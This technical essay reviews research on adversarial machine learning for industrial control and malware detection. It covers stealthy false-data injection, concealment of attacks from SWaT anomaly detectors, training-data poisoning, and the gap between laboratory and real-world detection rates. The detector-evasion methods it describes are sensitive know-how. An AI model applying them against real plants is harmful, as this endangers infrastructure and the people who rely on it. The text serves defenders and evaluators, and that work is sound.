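Some false readings produce no residual at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed this in 2009 for power grids, where operators estimate the state of the network from many meters at once. The usual model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the unknown state, *e* the measurement noise, and *H* a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state. Software finds the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best and checks the residual *z* − *Hx̂*.

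Now suppose that an attacker picks a false change of state *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. These are the readings that the meters would have given if the state had really been *x* + *c*, so the best estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*. The residual becomes

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before. No threshold on the residual can detect the attack unless it also raises an alarm on the honest readings.

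Two meters on one pipe are enough to show the effect. The state is the flow, *H* is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings, here in litres per second:

| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| 10 added to both | 60.2 | 59.8 | 60.0 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| 10 added to A only | 60.2 | 49.8 | 55.0 | +5.2 and −5.2 |

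The attacker has to know *H*. Here, that means knowing that both meters measure the same flow, while in a power grid it means knowing the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The attacker also has to control every meter for which *Hc* isn't zero, but doesn't need to know the true flow, the noise or the alarm threshold.

The reading from a third meter that the attacker couldn't alter would be inconsistent with the other two. More generally, if the protected meters are enough to determine the state on their own, any false state must be inconsistent with at least one of their readings. A small inconsistency may still stay below the threshold.

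This check uses readings from a single moment. A detector that also predicts each reading from the previous ones would flag a sudden jump of 10 litres per second, unless a pump command accounted for it. But Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can still evade such a detector by reporting exactly the readings the commands should have produced while moving the plant to an unsafe state.

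### Counting compromised sensors

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. If δ*ᵢ* is the change to input *i*, the limit is

|δ*ᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*

This limit fits a plant as poorly as it fits software, but for a different reason. To alter every reading slightly, an attacker must control every sensor or the network that connects them, and someone with that much access has little reason to keep the changes small. An attacker who controls only one level sensor can make it report any value but can't change the readings of the flow meter beside it. Some readings also can't change by a small amount, such as whether a pump is on or off.

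Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, therefore limit the number of compromised devices instead:

the number of inputs with δ*ᵢ* ≠ 0 is at most *k*

They tested the idea on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), the research plant that Urbina and colleagues also used. Their detector combined a neural network that predicts the next readings with a cumulative sum over ten readings. They assumed a strong attacker who knew the detector in full and could predict how the plant would behave, apart from sensor noise.

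When the detector monitored 12 continuous readings, such as levels and flows, it caught 24 of 34 attacks on the process. The attacker could hide 23 of these by controlling 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, 26 devices in all, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker could hide 27 by controlling 3.74 devices on average. The attacker couldn't hide the rest because it couldn't predict the sensor noise.

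For the 12 continuous readings, attackers needed to compromise an average of 1.4 sensors when the attack had triggered alarms on fewer than six sensors, and 5.63 when it had triggered alarms on six or more. In one case, an attack meant to drain a tank had raised alarms on four sensors, but falsifying the level sensor alone silenced all four. The detector used the level reading to predict the other readings, so falsifying it also changed those predictions. Monitoring more sensors therefore doesn't guarantee that accurate readings will expose a false one.

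The hidden attacks worked less reliably against a detector the attacker hadn't seen. When Zizzo and colleagues retrained the detector with the same data and design, 18 of the 23 attacks on continuous readings stayed hidden, but only 15 of the 27 on the mixed data did. Retraining offers some protection, but not enough for a plant to rely on.

Counting individual sensors can also make an attack seem harder than it is. Many sensors report through the same PLC, so an attacker who takes over one PLC may control a dozen readings at once. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this by considering attackers with different levels of access. One can read and alter everything, another can read everything but alter only one substation's readings, and the weakest can read and alter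 only that substation's data.

### Hiding from an autoencoder

Erba and colleagues attacked autoencoders that were among the best published detectors for water systems at the time. They used a simulated distribution network with 43 readings and a working testbed in Singapore with 82. The table gives the detection rate, which here means the share of time under attack that the detector flags.

| Readings that the attacker controls | Method of concealment | Simulated network | Testbed |
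|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay of old normal readings | 0% | 7% |
| All | Search with full knowledge of the detector | 14% | 7% |
| All | Neural network trained on normal readings | 14% | 31% |
| Those of one PLC | Replay of old normal readings | 36% | 64% |
| Those of one PLC | Search with full knowledge of the detector | 34% | 12% |
| Those of one PLC | Neural network trained on normal readings | 34% | 36% |

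Replaying old readings works best when the attacker controls all of them, because readings recorded together are consistent with one another. If the attacker can replace only some, yesterday's tank level appears beside today's pump flow, and the mismatch may itself raise an alarm. Erba and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings. On the simulated network, with sensors chosen to favour the attacker, replay increased the alarms until it covered at least 40 of the 43 readings. But replaying one PLC's readings on the same network reduced the detection rate from 60% to 36%, and on the testbed replay helped the attacker with as few as three well-chosen readings.

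Zizzo and colleagues also found partial replay weak. It required compromising an average of 10.26 devices on the mixed data, and it hid only two attacks when limited to continuous readings. Physical consistency is therefore an obstacle to the crudest kind of deception, but its size depends on which readings the attacker controls.

The methods that accounted for the relations between readings did better. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could cut its detection rate on the testbed from 68% to 12% by altering only four of the 82 readings. The neural-network method needed no knowledge of the detector beyond its general type. It learned the plant's normal behavior from recorded readings, much as the detector had, and replaced abnormal values with plausible ones. Sixteen hours of recorded data were enough to lower the testbed detection rate to 24%. Keeping the detector's design secret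 may therefore not protect it from an attacker who can watch the plant's traffic for a day.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the testbed. It caught four of five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were, although the attacker controlled every reading in the concealment test. In seven hours without an attack, the detector raised two ten-minute false alarms, a rate of about seven a day, which is too high for many plants.

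In both sets of experiments, the attacker could alter what the detector received without changing what the controllers received. This assumption makes concealment much easier. If the PLC and the detector receive the same false level reading, it has to mislead the PLC enough to cause harm and still look normal to the detector. Zizzo and colleagues describe earlier research on this harder task that found no effective attack, even though the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states. One negative result doesn't rule out such attacks, but operators have good reason to feed the detector the same signals that the controllers use, or a separately protected copy.

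### Contaminated training data

Detectors that learn only from normal data are also vulnerable to a simple form of poisoning, in which attack records end up in the training set. Someone could put them there by altering the plant's historian, or an engineer could export last year's data without knowing that it includes an intrusion.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT data. They either added attack records to the normal training data or added noise to some of the normal records. They chose the attack records either at random or for their similarity to the average normal record. The added or altered records ranged from 1% to 10% of the original training set. The table shows five of the detectors.

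| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1 with clean training data | Attack records missed with clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the training data are nearby | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
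| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after reduction to a few combined variables | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate a record | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

Performance fell most for the two detectors that compare a record with its neighbours. Randomly injecting attack records at a rate of 1% cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score from 0.85 to about 0.34. A handful of attack records in the training data are enough to give a later, similar attack close neighbours, which lowers its anomaly score. PCA summarises the whole training set in a few directions of variation, and a small number of bad records barely changes them. Noise in the normal records made little difference to any detector, though Ozbek and colleagues tried only one noise level.

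Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a detector. Contamination did not reduce the isolation forest's performance, but the forest missed 42% of attack records even with clean data. PCA is a more sensible compromise. If F1 is a fair measure of value, PCA does better on average than the local outlier factor when the chance of the worst contamination exceeds about 10%. An operator who has never audited the historian might reasonably estimate a higher chance.

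The losses may be larger than they would be in a plant. SWaT recorded one set of readings per second, and for most detectors Ozbek and colleagues divided these records at random between training and testing. At a contamination level of 1%, they added about 2,800 attack records, or one in 14 of those available for injection. Many test records therefore came from the same attacks as the injected ones, a few seconds apart. A new attack that affected the process differently would have fewer close neighbours among the injected records. For the LSTM autoencoder, some injected records could also have been in the test set, because the test set was the second half of the attack period and the injected records came from the whole period.

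The experiment may be too optimistic because Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with correctly labelled validation data. A plant whose training data contained unnoticed attacks would probably have them in its validation data too.

### Systems with several learned parts

Most experiments attack one model, but a machine may use several. In a driverless car, for example, one model detects lanes, another recognises obstacles and a third finds the kerb when the car parks. An attacker who can sometimes fool one of these models does not necessarily control the car.

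Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer a way to analyse such combinations. They describe the car as a state machine, a list of states such as "lane keeping", "passing", "decelerating" and "stopped", with rules for moving between them. In each state, the attacker tries to trigger a particular action and succeeds with probability α. Otherwise the car behaves as usual. The probability that the car enters a given next state is therefore

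α × (1 if the attacker's action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the usual probability)

This makes the problem a Markov decision process, a standard model for sequential decisions under uncertainty. Its solution gives the attacker's best choice in every state, where reaching the target sooner counts for more.

The attacker's best choice depends on weaknesses elsewhere in the system. Suppose an attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane. In this invented example, they can make it decelerate with probability 0.9 and then stop with probability 0.1, or make it start parking with probability 0.4 and then stop with probability 0.6. With one attempt at each step, and ignoring the car's usual behaviour, the first route succeeds 9% of the time and the second 24%. An engineer who looked at each model separately would fix the one that fails 90% of the time. Halving that failure rate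 would not affect the attacker's better route, but halving the 0.6 would cut that route's success rate to 12%.

Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress and report no measurements on a real system. They assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine and the probability of success in each state, and that a failed attempt has no effect. In practice, a failed attempt might push the car into an unintended third state. The framework is a useful reminder to test combinations of models, but it does not yet show how vulnerable any particular combination is.

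It also suggests a defence other than improving the models. Choi and colleagues ask whether developers could redesign the state machine. At the water plant, engineers might require a second, unrelated measurement to confirm the camera estimate before the plant switches to its storm settings, so that an attacker would have to fool both.

### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

A detection rate is a poor measure against an attacker who adapts to the detector. If the attacker always stays just below the threshold, every detector has a detection rate of zero. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose measuring the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in a variable that matters, such as the tank level, and the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

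The alarm rule determines how large the deviation can be. With a stateless test, the attacker can add an error equal to the threshold at every reading. With CUSUM, they can use up the threshold once, and after that they can add only *d* per reading. In the earlier example, the stateless test allows 1.5 cm a minute, while CUSUM allows 2.5 cm in the first minute and 0.5 cm in each later one.

Suppose both tests raise false alarms equally often, and the water plant's PLC starts filling the tank at 50 cm and stops at 80 cm. The tank overflows at 110 cm, as it does in the research plant. Under the stateless test, the attacker can make the reported level fall slowly while the real level rises by 1.2 cm a minute. The PLC never stops the inflow, and the tank overflows after 50 minutes. Under CUSUM, the reported level must keep rising, so it reaches 80 cm after 46 minutes. The PLC then stops the inflow,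 when the real level is about 105 cm.

This protects the tank for only one filling. If the attacker keeps adding 0.5 cm a minute while the tank empties, the error passes 30 cm after a total of 56 minutes, and the next filling can cause an overflow. CUSUM helps only if operators use the time it gives them to compare the reading with an independent gauge.

Urbina and colleagues measured the same contrast in the research plant with 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. Stateless tests prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms became very frequent. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes, a rate they consider tolerable. At that rate, a single tank would have more than eight false alarms a day, and a plant with 50 such detectors would have over 400. The estimate is also rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough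 time for only about three false alarms.

A more detailed model of the process can also slow an undetected attacker. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the research plant's filters and pipes. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low against the most detailed of three models, and less than three minutes against the other two. None of the models could keep the pH from falling that low if the attack continued. Whether two extra minutes matter depends on how quickly an operator or a safety system can act.

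The choice of controller can also limit the damage. In simulations of a power grid, Urbina and colleagues compared a controller that responds only to the current error with one that also responds to the error accumulated over time. When an attacker manipulated an actuator, the second controller gradually compensated and returned the grid to 60 Hz. The temporary deviation could still be large, and they note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The second controller did not reduce the lasting effect of false sensor readings, because a controller that receives a false value corrects towards the wrong target.

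The metric is limited by its assumption that an undetected attack raises no alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also considers "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at the same rate as the detector's usual false alarms. Operators who investigate eight false alarms a day would notice nothing unusual in the count. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates bounds on the states an attacker could drive the process into with these attacks. If those bounds include an overflow, the detector can't rule one out.

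*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses a similar calculation to warn operators in real time. Its metric rises when a hidden attack could have moved the process further from its estimated state, or when the process comes closer to an unsafe region. A first warning leaves operators time for routine precautions, and a second, more urgent one leaves time only for drastic action. The water plant might get the first warning whenever its tank was nearly full, since a small hidden error could then cause an overflow. Operators would then know to check the gauge by hand, even without any sign of an attack.

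### Physical checks and their limits

**Physical invariants** are relations that must hold in any working plant, such as the balance between inflow, outflow and level. They don't require a record of every normal situation, so they should be less likely than a learned model to raise an alarm when the season changes. They also allow tight thresholds when the equation is accurate, as it was for the research plant's tank. But an invariant compares readings with one another, so an attacker who controls all the readings in the equation can satisfy it, as in the example with two flow meters. Leaks, worn pumps and badly calibrated meters also violate it without any attack.

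A large plant may have no complete list of these relations. Urbina and colleagues recorded network traffic at a working US water facility with more than 100 PLCs and found 4,310 pairs of significantly correlated signals. For the pair they tested, an attacker who controlled only one signal could cause less deviation without being detected when the model used both signals than when it used one. But correlation is weaker evidence than a physical law. Two pumps may run together only because of an operating schedule, and a change of schedule would then look like an attack.

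**Independent sensors** address the weakness of invariants directly by increasing the number of devices an attacker has to control. Their value depends on how their readings reach the detector. A second water-level sensor wired to the same PLC adds nothing against someone who has taken over that PLC. A float switch with its own cable to the safety system is a much better check on the tank, even though it can detect only that the water has reached a certain height. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attacks on the plant's network but would hamper normal operation. Many field devices are decades old and don't support authentication. Authentication also wouldn't help if the attacker had compromised the computer that runs the detector.

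**Watermarked control signals** test whether a sensor reading responds to the plant's own actions. The controller adds a small, random, secret variation to a command, such as changing a dosing pump's speed by up to 1%. The chlorine reading should show a matching variation shortly afterwards. A replayed recording from yesterday would contain yesterday's variation instead, so the attack would fail the test even if the attacker controlled every sensor.

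The method has limits. An attacker who can see the altered commands and has a good model of the process could calculate the matching response. The variation has to be large enough to stand out from sensor noise, which makes control less precise and may wear out equipment. A pump that is only on or off can't carry the variation without extra switching. Urbina and colleagues avoided switching the research plant's pumps rapidly because it would have damaged them. Erba and colleagues assumed a monitoring system that doesn't actively probe the plant, so their results don't show how well their concealment would work against one that does.

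**Training on altered attacks** is the closest equivalent to the adversarial training of malware detectors. Erba and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to detectors that learn only from normal data, because they have no attack class. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used classifiers that learn both normal and attack classes. They adapted a method from image recognition to produce 112,480 altered attack records from SWaT, trained the classifiers on these records combined with normal data, and report 95% accuracy on real attacks.

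The result is weaker than it seems. About 12% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate. Mustafa and colleagues say they didn't train on the real attack data, but they made the altered records from the same dataset they used for the test, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise those particular attacks. The method also changes numbers according to their effect on a classifier, without checking whether the altered readings could occur together in a working plant.

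## How much of a malware detector's reported accuracy survives outside the laboratory?

A malware detector, like an anomaly detector, can score well because the test resembles its training data. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. At a false positive rate of 1%, detectors that caught about 95% of malware in the laboratory caught only 17% on people's own computers. Training on data from such computers raised this to 49%. These figures cover only programs that an antivirus product's earlier checks had failed to classify, so a complete product would do better.

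Even if a detector keeps its laboratory detection rate in the field, nearly all of its alarms will be false when malware is rare among the files it scans.

### Rare malware and false alarms

The base rate is how common malware is among all the files examined. If π is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose that one file in 10,000 is malicious and the detector catches 99% of malware. Of a million files, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 files are harmless, and the number of false alarms they cause depends on the false positive rate:

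| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one correct alarm, so the false positive rate matters far more here. At this base rate, the water plant, which scans 300 files a week from its contractor, would receive one malicious file about every 33 weeks. In that time, its staff would investigate about 100 false alarms at a false positive rate of 1%, or ten at 0.1%. Their alarm budget is the number of false alarms they can investigate in a given time. If it is one a week, they need a false positive rate of at most 1/300, or 0.33%.

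The base rate of one in 10,000 is an illustration, and real base rates vary widely. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how researchers test malware detectors, collected estimates for Android apps that ranged from 6% to 18.8%. It also cites research in which most software download events on desktop computers were malicious. At a base rate of 10%, a detector with 99% detection and 1% false positives would have a precision of 92%, compared with 1% at a base rate of one in 10,000. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to the plant without the base rate.

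### Ten common mistakes

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten pitfalls, including ignoring the base rate. Most of them make a detector look better than it is.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the detector will meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong, or change later |
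| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as files from the future |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a side effect of how researchers collected the data |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers don't compare the model with simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides something important, such as many false alarms |
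| Base rate fallacy | Researchers interpret the results as if attacks were more common than they are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and don't discuss the practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attackers who target the model itself |

Arp and colleagues looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers read each paper and decided unclear cases in its favor. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Unsuitable threat models, laboratory-only tests and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. Spurious correlations were fully present in 20% and the base rate fallacy in 10%. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfall instances found in them.

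These percentages are a rough guide to malware research, because only six of the 30 papers were about malware detection and the reviewers picked papers in which machine learning was prominent. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied all agreed that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper.

To measure the effect of sampling bias, Arp and colleagues trained Drebin, the Android detector from earlier sections, on two datasets. Both contained the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, but the 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in one and from Google Play in the other. Researchers can easily create the first mixture by accident. In AndroZoo, a large public collection of apps, about 80% of all apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus programs come from Chinese stores.

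Drebin detected 96.4% of the malware in the mixed dataset but 84.6% when all apps came from Google Play, so the share it missed more than quadrupled. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because ten in every 11 apps were benign. A link to play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict, so the model had partly learned to recognise the store instead of the malware. Even the 84.6% is probably too high because this experiment ignored the age of the apps.

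Network intrusion detectors can also score well because the test data is easy. Arp and colleagues re-examined Kitsune, which uses 13 neural networks and 115 features of each network packet, on a recording of an attack on household devices. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets. A simple rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window detected 99.6%, because the attack clearly changed the volume of traffic. The rule would probably fail against a quieter attack, but its success shows that the recording was too easy to justify using 13 neural networks.

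Such differences in test data may also explain why researchers disagree about which method is best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares careful studies of intrusion detection that reach contradictory rankings. In one study, random forests reached 99.9% accuracy and neural networks 98%, while in two others, different neural networks ranked first. Le attributes the contradictions mainly to test design, since the studies differ in many details that can change a score by more than two points.

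### Testing on the future

For malware, the most thoroughly studied of these design choices is how researchers divide their files into training and test sets. Many have used cross-validation, in which they shuffle the files, divide them into parts (often ten), train on all but one part and test on the part left out, then repeat until every part has been the test set. This works well when the data don't change over time, but malware does, and it comes in families of closely related variants. After shuffling, the training set is likely to contain relatives of almost every malicious test file, including some that appeared years after the test file did.

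Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules to prevent this and related errors:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The malicious and benign files in each set must come from the same period. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old software from new, for example by noticing functions that a recent version of Android introduced.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share that the detector would meet in use.

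They tested the rules on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives F1 scores for Drebin and for MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another.

| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
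| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Following the rules lowered Drebin's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Testing with the wrong share of malware can hide this loss completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the correct time order but made 90% of both the training and test sets malicious, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. A program that flagged every app would have done about as well on that test, scoring about 0.95 with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9.

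A single score for two years also doesn't show when a detector gets worse, so Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time. Researchers plot a score such as F1 for each month of the test period and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. A detector that declines steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has an area of 0.7, the same as one that stays at 0.7. A plant operator who replaces the model every few months would prefer the declining detector because it scores higher at first. The extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), therefore lets researchers compare detectors over a chosen window, such as the next three months.

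Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs flagged, about 13% of AndroZoo, because they couldn't be labeled reliably. Arp and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *TESSERACT*, later advised against removing such files from a test, since a detector in use has to classify them too. The scores of 0.58 and 0.32 may therefore still be too high.

### Concept drift and late labels

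These scores decline because of concept drift. Malware developers cause part of the drift deliberately. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and change the code until no product detects it. The usual remedy is active learning, the periodic labelling and retraining that Herzog and colleagues used for Android apps.

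Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. *Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics* found clear drops in performance even in models with larger training sets. It suggests that developers may do better by training on fewer but more recent files and retraining every few months.

Retraining also requires correct labels, which take time to obtain. Botacin and Gomes's *Towards more realistic evaluations* lists label delays as one of the ways experiments differ from actual use. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), a review of how researchers apply machine learning to security, reports delays from ten days to more than two years. It cites a 30-day study in which antivirus products needed about 19 days to detect most of the threats.

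If a vendor waits 19 days for labels and retrains every 30 days, the newest files in the training set are 19 days old when a model is released and 49 days old when the next one is released. If a plant installs updates only every three months, those files would be about 110 days old by the time the plant replaced its model.

Many experiments ignore the delay in labeling files and let the model learn from each file's correct label immediately. In an experiment in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, a drift detector that triggered retraining improved results considerably when labels were available immediately. With a one-day delay, the model without the drift detector did better overall, although the precision of both models fell sharply.

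A model can avoid waiting for labels by labeling new files itself. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes these "pseudo-labels" because malware usually changes gradually, so a model that is still mostly right can follow the change in small steps. *Machine Learning (In) Security* warns that an attacker who fools the model also corrupts its next training set. Pseudo-labels therefore seem better suited to natural drift than to a determined attacker.

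Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied drift and deliberate evasion together. Their subject was AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts with few new labels by learning features that are distributed alike in old and new files. They tested it over five monthly updates against two attackers:

| Attacker | Success without a defence | Success with the best defence in the abstract |
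|---|---|---|
| Knows the whole model and alters its input numbers | 100% | 3.2% |
| Sees only the detector's scores and alters working programs | 13% | 5.1% |

The attacker's 13% success rate with real programs is a better guide for the water plant than the 100% figure, which applies only in the feature space. Training on altered versions of new malware cut the 13% to 5.1% with little loss of ordinary detection. Li and colleagues also tried adding altered versions of old malware, which lowered the attacker's success rate to 3.2% but reduced detection accuracy by 32–44% and required about 77 times the computing resources for training.

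Neither kind of defence protected against the other attacker. Vendors who call an adaptive detector robust should therefore say which attack it resisted. Li and colleagues studied only one adaptive detector, so others may behave differently.

### From the sandbox to people's computers

The experiments so far used data collected for research. Kaya and colleagues used rarer data, records of what programs did on the computers of an antivirus vendor's customers.

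They studied behavioural detection, which relies on dynamic analysis. Researchers usually record a program's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. A security product on a customer's computer (an "endpoint") can't wait for sandbox results before letting a program start, so it has to classify the program from its behaviour on that computer.

The endpoint data contained about a million records from Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The records came from about 25,000 benign and 900 malicious programs, none of which the vendor's earlier checks could classify. For comparison, Kaya and colleagues collected records of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained three types of model on programs from before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the best type's results at a false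 positive rate of 1%.

| Training records | Test records | Detection rate | After improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | about 95% | – |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | 17% | 22% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49% | 52% |

**Harder programs** explain much of the gap. Signatures and other quick checks had already handled the easy cases, so the programs that reached the behavioural detector were unusually difficult. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on endpoints, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, even though the records still came from a sandbox.

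Harmless programs were also difficult to classify. Updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, made up nearly 8% of the benign test programs. The endpoint-trained model gave these updates an average malware score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for benign records, presumably because they make sensitive changes to the computer. Software that reprograms PLCs may look suspicious for similar reasons, and very few antivirus customers run it. The water plant's engineering workstation could therefore have more false alarms than an office computer.

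About 28% of the endpoint test programs were borderline, meaning that between 1 and 19 antivirus engines flagged them. Excluding these programs raised the endpoint-trained model's detection rate from 49% to 67%.

The models also learned patterns that held in the sandboxes but not on the endpoints. In one sandbox, a file name apparently connected with the Sogou web browser appeared in the records of 9% of programs, all of them malicious. On the endpoints, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such artefacts and traced them to how each sandbox's owner had set it up. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early, so the models also learned to treat short records as a sign of malware. On the endpoints, short records were no more likely to come from malware than longer ones.

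A drift detector helped little. In one test it raised the detection rate on endpoints from 17% to about 26%, but only by leaving 68% of the malicious records and 46% of the benign ones unclassified, for someone else to examine. Better training data and a method that rewards consistent verdicts on the same program produced the modest improvements in the table.

The study could understate how well current detectors perform. Its data are from 2018 and one vendor, and its test included only about 400 malicious endpoint programs, though a gap of 46 points is still far larger than chance would explain in a sample of that size. A vendor would also have more endpoint data for training. Training on a quarter, half and all of the available data gave detection rates of 35%, 41% and 46%. If each further doubling added five points, a vendor would need about 1,000 times as much data to reach 95%.

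Other choices made the detectors look better. Kaya and colleagues picked the best 20 versions of each model by their results on test data, because there was too little endpoint malware to set some aside for model selection. The models also classified each program from its full record, after it had finished running. A useful alarm about ransomware has to come before it encrypts the engineers' project files, when the model has less data.

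### EMBER2024 and evasive malware

Few researchers can obtain endpoint records, but public datasets can include harder tests. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset that Huynh and colleagues recommend for their evaluation protocol. It contains 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They are of six types, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Files from the first 52 weeks are for training, and those from the last 12 are for testing. Half of each week's files are malicious.

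Joyce and colleagues trained a standard model made up of many decision trees on static features. It detected 94.5% of malware in the test weeks at a false positive rate of 1%. They conclude that the model can handle several weeks of drift. That is encouraging for a vendor that updates its detector often, but 12 weeks of data can't show how well the model would work on a workstation that goes a year without an update. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, just under 1% of the files the same detector flagged would be malware.

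Joyce and colleagues also tested the model on two harder groups of malware. One consists of families that don't appear in the training set. The other, called the challenge set, consists of files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected at first, but that at least five detected in another scan a month or more later. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which in effect averages precision over all detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of test files that are malware.

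| Malicious files | Number | Share of the test | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test files | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every product missed at first | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The challenge files, on which the model scored 0.572, seem to be hard to recognise for the same reasons that they evaded the commercial products. The lower scores are partly an effect of the base rate, but that can't explain most of the drop to 0.572, because malware was even rarer in the test of new families, where the model scored 0.899. Age can't explain it either, since the challenge files come from the whole 64 weeks, including the training period.

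Joyce and colleagues discarded files with one to four independent detections from EMBER2024 because they couldn't label them as benign or malicious. A similar omission raised the detection rate from 49% to 67% in Kaya and colleagues' endpoint test. EMBER2024 also labels a file benign if no product ever detects it, so the dataset can't be used to measure how well a model finds malware that every product missed.

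### Better than older methods?

Raza, Umair and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Malware Detection and AI Integration*. They reviewed 105 studies from 2019 to 2025 and conclude that AI models trained on diverse, high-quality data "consistently outperform conventional methods". They add that explanations and careful feature selection strengthen this advantage.

This doesn't directly contradict the field results, because an AI model can beat signatures on the same test and still miss half of the malware on people's computers. The condition about data quality also matters, because much of the performance loss in the other studies came from data that didn't resemble actual use.

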